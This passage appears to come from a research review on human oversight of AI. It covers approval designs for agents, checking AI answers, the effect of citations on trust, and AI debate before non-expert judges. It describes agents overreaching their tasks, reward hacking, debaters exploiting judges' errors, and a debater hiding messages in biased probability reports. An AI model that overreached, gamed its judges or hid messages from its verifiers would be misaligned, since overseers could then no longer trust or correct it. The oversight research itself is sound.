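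One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
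|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model decides some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person writes rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every action. The 14.5-point difference from the second group was less certain. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time in such a short session, because people had to write the rules first.

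The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them later. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (67%), compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Never" rules could explain part of the gap in approval rates, because they had already removed the actions that people disliked most. They can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreach actions still went ahead in the group with rules, counting those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Participants reported high control with all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to what they had blocked.

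Some of this overreach was probably welcome. All 31 people with rules who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many real users would be glad of the call. The money and messages were also imaginary. But participants had said beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle some of these actions. In 56 cases, they were later asked about an action to which they had said "never", and they approved it in 24. These approvals are better evidence of a problem because they went against the participants' own stated wishes.

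The second group shows a weakness in combining software with people. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the person, but people then approved them 46% of the time. A check that detects a problem and asks the user what to do works only if the user answers correctly. Auto mode instead blocks the action by default, and the agent has to find another way or ask.

### Replacing the reviewer or helping them

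These results make a strong case for giving routine approvals to software instead of people. Software doesn't get tired, and in the one large comparison it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Mitchell and colleagues, who write that "oversight degrades the overseer", nevertheless want designers to build agents around the needs of overseers, whose skills they think AI use erodes.

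Proposed safeguards include having agents group related changes for review and limiting what they can do without permission. Before a consequential step, an agent might ask the user what assumption their approval depends on. Employers could enforce breaks and have people regularly work without AI. They could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers still catch them. Anthropic's experiment used much the same method. In daily work, canaries could give reviewers feedback they otherwise lack.

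Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with Anthropic, because they also want automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. Both approaches would reduce the number of routine prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why that would help by comparing a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. The first reviewer can read each request, but the second will probably start clicking "Approve" out of habit long before the last one. The paper models this effect and does not measure it in people, but Anthropic's testers behaved in much the same way.

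Mitchell and colleagues' proposals draw on research into aviation, automation and decision-making, but nobody has tested them together on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Many of the proposals also require an employer. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their desktop at home, for example, has no colleague to take the next shift. Losing skills is also less of a concern for home users who could never read the agent's commands.

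Designers can avoid much of the problem for files by asking for approval later. Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command without asking, see which files the command changed and undo a mistake. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the original files remained safe until the user decided whether to accept the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

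A non-expert can judge a list of deleted photographs much more easily than the command that would delete them, though they could still stop paying attention if the list is long. YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. The prompt names the file instead of showing the command.

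## Explanations, evidence and AI assistance for a person checking an answer

People often have nothing to compare an AI system's answer with, whereas someone reading a list of deleted photographs knows which ones they wanted to keep. Designers try to help by adding the system's reasons, a confidence score, links to sources, or a report from a second AI system that has checked the answer. All of these can make people more confident in an answer, but only some help them tell whether it is right.

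### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one of its examples, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. A person can check whether the path crosses a wall, and needs to solve the maze themselves only if it does. If the system hadn't drawn the path, they would have to trust its answer or solve the maze.

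A diagnosis is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system tells someone that their headaches are migraines, and explains that migraines often affect one side of the head, cause nausea and get worse in bright light. The diagnosis can be wrong even if all of this is true. The patient can confirm that they have these symptoms, but they don't know which other illnesses cause them, or whether the system has missed something that would worry a doctor.

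The same style of explanation can let a person check an answer in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two systems that explain their answers by highlighting text. One is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted article, which settles the question. The other is asked whether a film review is positive, answers yes, and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. Readers can find this out only by reading the whole review, and then they no longer need the system.

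Much research on explainable AI has aimed for faithful explanations, which describe how a system really reached its answer. Fok and Weld think such explanations can help developers find faults in a system, but that faithfulness matters less for a single decision. For example, a person can check a path through a maze just as easily if the system found it by luck.

Some explanations let people verify only part of what they need to know. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but there may be another way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves very little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a patient checking a diagnosis would need to know how well other illnesses fit their symptoms.

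Fok and Weld want people and AI systems to achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either does alone. Even an inaccurate system can help. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI system only 10%, but the system's explanations always make clear whether it is right. The person can accept the system's correct answers and classify the remaining images alone, getting 82% right overall.

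Fok and Weld list 29 published results and judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of them. In all five, people and AI did better together than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores. All 29 results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. It would be a stronger test to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

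Other researchers have tried to make people think harder about the AI's advice. One way is to require people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this approach, called cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer because an AI system gave it. Cognitive forcing takes more time and effort, and it can't give people knowledge they lack, so a patient who has to guess at a diagnosis first still can't check the AI's.

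Language models make the problem more pressing because they explain almost every answer. Si and colleagues gave people explanations written by a language model to help them check facts. The explanations made people rely on the model more, even when it was wrong, although contradictions in an explanation made them more careful. The study had only 16 participants per group, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, but their own experiment with 308 people had the same result.

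### Sending the doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper from a team at Google DeepMind, includes an experiment that compared several kinds of help with fact-checking, a task AI developers need people to do. The participants had no special skill in checking facts. The 1,918 sentences they checked came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained raters had already labelled each sentence, and the team treated their majority verdict as correct.

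The team also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

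The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual participants and 80.6% for a majority vote of several participants. But the AI did much worse when its confidence was low, so the team accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the participants' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination judged 89.3% of all the sentences correctly, more than people or the AI alone.

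The true gain may be a little smaller, because the team chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the result. By the team's figures, the method also left about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 wrong verdicts unchecked, because the AI's confidence in them was high. Asking people about the doubtful cases can catch only errors that the AI is unsure about, and a model that makes the same mistake in every run will appear certain.

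### Showing evidence without a verdict

The team then asked what help people should get with the doubtful sentences. It divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individual participants were right in three of the groups. The 45% figure is estimated from the others.

| What participants saw | All doubtful sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
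|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence score did not solve the problem, even though the score was fairly accurate and people had read an explanation of it. People who saw only the search results and quotations improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

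Quotations probably work better because they leave the conclusion to the reader, so they can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Someone who sees the AI's verdict first may read the quotations looking for support for it. Search results alone made almost no difference, at 68.7%, so the AI's selection of relevant passages seems to have mattered. Software also confirmed that each quotation came word for word from the search results, so people only had to judge whether it was relevant and trustworthy.

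The evidence that verdicts mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The team compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only quotations reliably raised overall accuracy. With nine comparisons, that one improvement could be due to chance. Overall accuracy with quotations was also not reliably higher than with the version that gave reasoning and verdicts. Every kind of help made people slower.

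The combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the team collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and used their majority vote for the doubtful sentences. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some participants had more practice. In a later round, practised participants brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Much of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from practice. By then, seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score lowered people's accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

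The team also offered to double some participants' pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not reduce the tendency to agree with the AI when it was wrong. This suggests that laziness is not the only problem, because people who want to be right may still think that agreeing with the AI is the best way to do it.

### Sources that few people open

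Many AI systems now give links with their answers, so in principle anyone can check them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) measured how often people use such links by tracking the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the page. Participants clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages.

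They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether. These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for search wording and individual habits, but the summaries may not have caused them.

The 1% figure is imperfect because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries in April, when some may have differed from the ones people had seen. Most searches also matter little, and it is reasonable to accept a summary that gives a shop's opening hours. But if a link is the only protection against a false claim, and 1% of readers open it, then execution reliability is at most 0.01. Under the error formula, the claim then gets past at least 99% of readers, however good the source is.

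Citations can raise trust in an answer even when nobody opens them. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers, which had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were search results that matched the answer. For others, they were random citations from earlier participants' questions, unrelated to the answer. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations did not raise trust reliably more than one.

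In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked the citations in 9.8% of the answers that had any. Moving the mouse over a citation, which showed the web address, counted as checking, so people may have opened even fewer pages. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. Checking may have worked, but suspicious people may also have been more likely to check.

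*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a more worrying result from a larger experiment, in which 4,927 Americans saw AI-written answers to questions on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. References raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were real. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. Ding and colleagues' participants may have been better at noticing bad citations because a link from someone else's question can look out of place, while an invented reference can look plausible.

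Li and Aral also tested a design that coloured parts of the answer to show how confident the AI was. This reduced trust, even when the colours marked some parts as highly certain. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has a reason to add references and leave out signs of uncertainty, whether or not this helps anyone judge the answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six AI models instructed to cite their sources. The models gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers, but how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy.

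Sources can still help people who have a reason to use them. Kim and colleagues asked participants to answer difficult factual questions using an AI system's answers, some of which were wrong. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations made them more likely to accept both. These participants were trying to get the answers right, unlike most people who search for something in passing. The results are consistent with the DeepMind experiment, where the quotations were already on the screen. Putting the relevant passage beside each claim is a simple improvement, though it doesn't show readers what the AI left out. Ought's judges accepted false claims about film reviews because of such omissions.

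### What people know that the model doesn't

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an imperfect AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant did alone. This result is one of the main reasons for optimism about AI help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, but there was none for the questions about stories.

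Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered an exam question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's. The length of the conversations is weak evidence for this, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole result. Participants scored 57.2% alone on questions with four possible answers, which is what someone would score by knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. If that person answered the questions they knew and left the others to an assistant that was right 66% of the time, they would score about 81%, more than the 75.4% that participants scored with the assistant.

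The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the assistant does equally well on the questions they don't know. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. But people and the assistant could do better together even if nobody caught the assistant in a mistake. The story questions are more encouraging, because looking up a quotation is the kind of check Fok and Weld recommend.

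For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, each with two possible answers, first alone and then after talking to an AI model. When asked directly, the model answered three of the four correctly. Participants received advice based on what had worked for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as testing whether the model would contradict itself.

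Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. The chance of a bonus for good questioning made no difference.

Some participants caught the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant chose the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from what the model said, or both. In another 20, the model itself gave the right answer in the conversation. Looking for contradictions helps people who don't know the subject, but it can't expose a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

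### Research that makes people more certain of a wrong answer

In the first experiment, people typically spent about seven minutes on a question and could not look anything up. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw a written answer by GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, and learned that such answers were usually but not always right. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using AI. Half of them also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

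| Group | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 53 or so | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 53 or so | 73% |
| No AI help | 10 | 73% |

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people who spent 20 minutes on research did no better than if they had accepted those answers. The suggested questions didn't help either, perhaps because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

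The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. The effect also appeared in the later part of the experiment, when people received an extra $15 for each correct answer.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen to a careful person. It asked which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 suggested, among other things, checking that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked them up would find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly and might trust its answer more. But both sentences began with the same words, so this check gave no reason to prefer either. The useful check was to look up the one word that differed.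 Even a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms them can think they are making progress in checking the answer.

The ten people without AI help were not part of the random assignment, so the comparison with them is only suggestive. Their scores varied two to three times as much as those of the other groups. Two got 90% and 88% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. With so few people, the wider spread may be luck, but GPT-4's answers may also have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to its own. If so, a second reviewer who saw the same AI answer would be less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

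### When models know more than their overseers

People's own knowledge will contribute less as models improve. The person who knows 43% of the exam answers could add about 15 percentage points to the score of a model that is right 66% of the time, but only about four points if the model is right 90% of the time. They would add nothing to a model that already knows everything they know. Most people have little left to add to today's models on these exam questions.

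Deferring to a more accurate model can be a good way to get answers. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, that person would be sensible to accept the system's answer, even if it later proves wrong. But accepting the answer doesn't protect them from the remaining errors. It also doesn't protect them from a model that is usually right but occasionally dishonest, because people stop checking a model that has a good record on ordinary questions.

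The overseer may have an opinion before the check begins. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who assess whether a powerful model is safe will probably know, or guess, that the model claims to be safe. They may also have seen it do excellent work, and their employer may be hoping for a particular result. Hiding the model's verdict, as the DeepMind team did, is harder when the people checking can predict it.

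Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, and that their results provide little evidence about the prospects for scalable oversight in general. They recommend comparing any new method with simply accepting the model's answer, and testing whether it still works as models improve and questions get harder. Researchers should also report people's accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong, because a method can improve it without changing overall accuracy much. In the first experiment, for example, participants who read the model's arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall than the others, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

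## Debate between AI systems before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question and point out flaws in each other's arguments, and a person decides who won. The judge therefore has help weighing the arguments, unlike someone who reads one model's arguments for both answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to win such debates, so that people could judge answers far beyond their own ability. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie.

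### How a dispute narrows

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether an 80-page lease allows a dog. Model A answers yes and model B answers no. Both can read the whole lease, but the tenant sees only the passages they quote, and software confirms that each quotation is genuine.

1. B quotes clause 14, which bans all animals.
2. A quotes clause 52, which exempts the animals listed in Schedule C.
3. B quotes the whole of Schedule C: "fish; caged birds".

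If A has no reply, B wins. The tenant only had to read three short passages and check whether a dog is on a list of two items. The tenant hasn't checked the other clauses, one of which might contain another exception, but A had every reason to look for one and would have quoted any it found. Irving and colleagues' rules also keep the debate short, because a debater who drops a point to start a new argument loses.

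Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. A consultant arguing that the dog is allowed could quote clause 52 without mentioning Schedule C, and the tenant would have to think to ask about it.

Debate can also narrow a dispute over a long calculation. Suppose AI system A reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and system B says it is wrong. A states the intermediate result halfway through, and B says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the half B chose, and after 20 halvings only one step is left for the judge to check.

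### What the theory assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any question a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer needed an extremely long time. They offer this as an analogy, since real models don't argue perfectly and people are not algorithms.

In the original theory, the honest debater may need an impossible amount of computing power to refute a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, one debater writes out all its reasoning, the other points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step,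 so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. This works for any argument that people could check in full given enough time.

The proofs treat the person as an oracle, a black box whose answers are correct by definition. The right answer to the whole question is whatever follows from the answers the person would give to each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible, and leave open whether debate would still work if the person answered some questions incorrectly.

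One of their versions allows for disagreement between people. Suppose A is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because its method is flawed. A must also estimate how likely a person is to agree with the exclusion, say 75%. If B disputes the estimate, human raters consider the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This deals with random variation between raters, but if most of them overlook the same flaw, their opinion still counts as the truth.

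The protocol would also need many raters. If a change in the raters' opinions changes the probability of the final answer by at most the same amount, the protocol needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to detect a difference of about a sixth of a percentage point. A practical version would have to accept much less precision.

Debate makes a judge's systematic errors more harmful, because a single judgement can decide the whole question and the debaters influence which judgement that is. A dishonest debater who knows of a false belief the judge holds can steer the dispute towards it. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

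### Flaws that neither side can find

Even a perfect judge can't settle a debate over an obfuscated argument, in which one step is wrong but neither debater can find it in a reasonable time.

Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only one and the number itself divide it. A splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The number is actually the product of two different large primes, so exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. B can use a fast test to find out that the number isn't prime. But finding the divisor is much harder, and we can suppose that neither model can do it. If B challenges a range at random, there is a 99.9% chance that A's claim about that range is true and B loses.

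In this case B could explain the fast test to the judge instead, but many long arguments have no such shortcut. Changing the rules doesn't solve the problem. If B loses whenever it can't find the flaw, A can win with false arguments, so debate is no longer sound. If B can win by insisting that a flaw exists somewhere, it can defeat true arguments too, so debate is no longer complete.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) lets B estimate probabilities instead of choosing one claim to attack. B could say that exactly one range contains a divisor and that each range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. A can gain only by showing that these estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the divisor is either. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. But this guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which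 roughly means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion (Holland, Zhu and Xue, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

### Judges who could not read the story

The best-known experiments with people made judges non-experts by hiding a text from them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard two-choice questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and could read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they chose, which averaged 3.5% of the story.

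*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. In both experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
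| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When GPT-4 made the arguments, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

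Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by generating many versions of each argument and picking the one that another AI model found most convincing. As the models became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This is some evidence that better debaters won't make debate less reliable, at least when the facts are in a text that both sides can quote.

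The judges' lack of expertise was unusually easy to make up for, because they could read as well as anyone and one good quotation could give them everything they were missing. But a quotation from a program doesn't help someone who can't read code. The debaters' quotations also had to be genuine, because a dishonest debater could otherwise make up a different story, as Khan and colleagues point out.

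Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because a real assistant usually tries to give the right answer. When Khan and colleagues let an AI judge read the stories, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Human judges would probably have done at least as well by accepting that model's answers as they did by judging debates, where they scored 88%. But this assumes that the model reports its answer honestly, and researchers want debate for cases where it might not.

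### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often have opinions about the claims they judge, which they wouldn't have about a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Among people with mainstream beliefs, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

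In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten less familiar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it had funded research and then lost interest.

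Next, participants either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose again. Nobody was allowed to look anything up. The table shows how many people were right before and after, and how many changed their minds in each direction.

| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
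|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 29 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and most of the gain came from people who had started with a false general belief. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but people's average confidence rose by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 for debate.

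The gain of 16 percentage points from debate probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would have risen if people had guessed again, and its final score is not reliably above chance. But guessing doesn't explain why, after a debate, people who had been wrong switched more often (19 of 54) than people who had been right (4 of 38). After consultancy, people switched about equally often in both directions, as one would expect if the consultant could persuade them of either answer.

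Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Among all 324 people who read a debate and then judged the same question, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This is a better estimate because the combined group started close to 50%. About four in ten people still chose the false statement after reading a debate, and a web search could have settled many of these questions.

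Combining people's judgements seemed to help more than discussion did. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers did not give the models a belief in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, and made no reliable difference for several others. Many of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from a debate than people did.

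### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate in which the judge can see everything the debaters can. Earlier experiments of this kind, by Kenton and colleagues, had found little or no benefit from debate. In the new experiments, an AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI model judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer, which made the comparison with consultancy fairer.

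In three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. In both unsuccessful pairs, the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead. The research on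 nurses suggests that people may also check less when they think someone else has checked, but this experiment had no human judges.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting both sides reply to each other changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases in the successful pairs. If the same is true of human judges, a non-expert could read one good criticism instead of a long debate. If the critic also named an input that makes the program fail, someone who can't read code could check the criticism by running the program on that input.

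These tests used finished models, and training models to debate may have different effects. Carro and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2026 that examined such training. Kenton and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

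### Accurate statements with a hidden purpose

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can prove the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also hints at poor maintenance. Each statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the judge may form an opinion on a question that nobody debated. The opponent has little reason to object, because the cause of the damage doesn't affect who wins.

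Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can hide information in its reports in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols. In this protocol, debater A reports a probability at each step, and debater B may challenge it. B has to let small differences pass because its own estimates are imprecise. If the true probability is 60%, A could report 61% to send one hidden message and 59% to send the opposite one. A single report reveals almost nothing, but reports that are consistently too high or too low over many steps reveal the message without affecting who wins.

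Their proposed remedy lets B also challenge the average of many recent reports, which makes a consistent bias much easier to detect but gives the verifier more work. It wouldn't stop a debater from choosing accurate evidence for the wrong reasons, as in the bridge example.

The proof measures how much information the debate contains about the hidden message, but Holland and colleagues did not test whether the message changes anyone's beliefs. A person probably wouldn't notice that hundreds of probabilities were each one point too high. Selective evidence about the bridge seems more likely to influence people, but that also needs an experiment.

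### What the judge still has to understand

Debate judges may not need to know the subject, but they must follow the argument and notice when a reply misses the point. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 38% of them, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 17% the judge misunderstood the question. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates, some of which also involved errors by the judge. Better debaters would make that last problem less common, and requiring a second round would prevent judges from stopping too soon, but neither change would help a judge who overlooks a clear argument.

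Judges can sometimes check a step without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate comes down to whether the free functor is unique. Both sides agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A person with basic mathematics can see, without understanding these terms, that the free functor must then be unique. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. The judge would then depend on the other debater to notice.

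Debate still leaves the judge with difficult judgements when the answer depends on many test results, as does splitting a safety assessment into small questions. One debater could summarise how the results add up, and the other could challenge any part of the summary. But to settle a challenge, the judge may need to know how to weigh one result against another, which Irving and colleagues suggest could require understanding probabilistic reasoning.

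Debates are easiest for non-experts to judge when the dispute comes down to something they can check themselves, such as a list of permitted animals or a program that crashes. If the final step requires expertise, they still have to decide which debater to believe, and both will have argued as convincingly as they could.

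## Training AI systems against the judgement of human raters

AI models can learn to argue convincingly without taking part in a debate. Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how human raters would rate an answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model can rate far more answers than people could.

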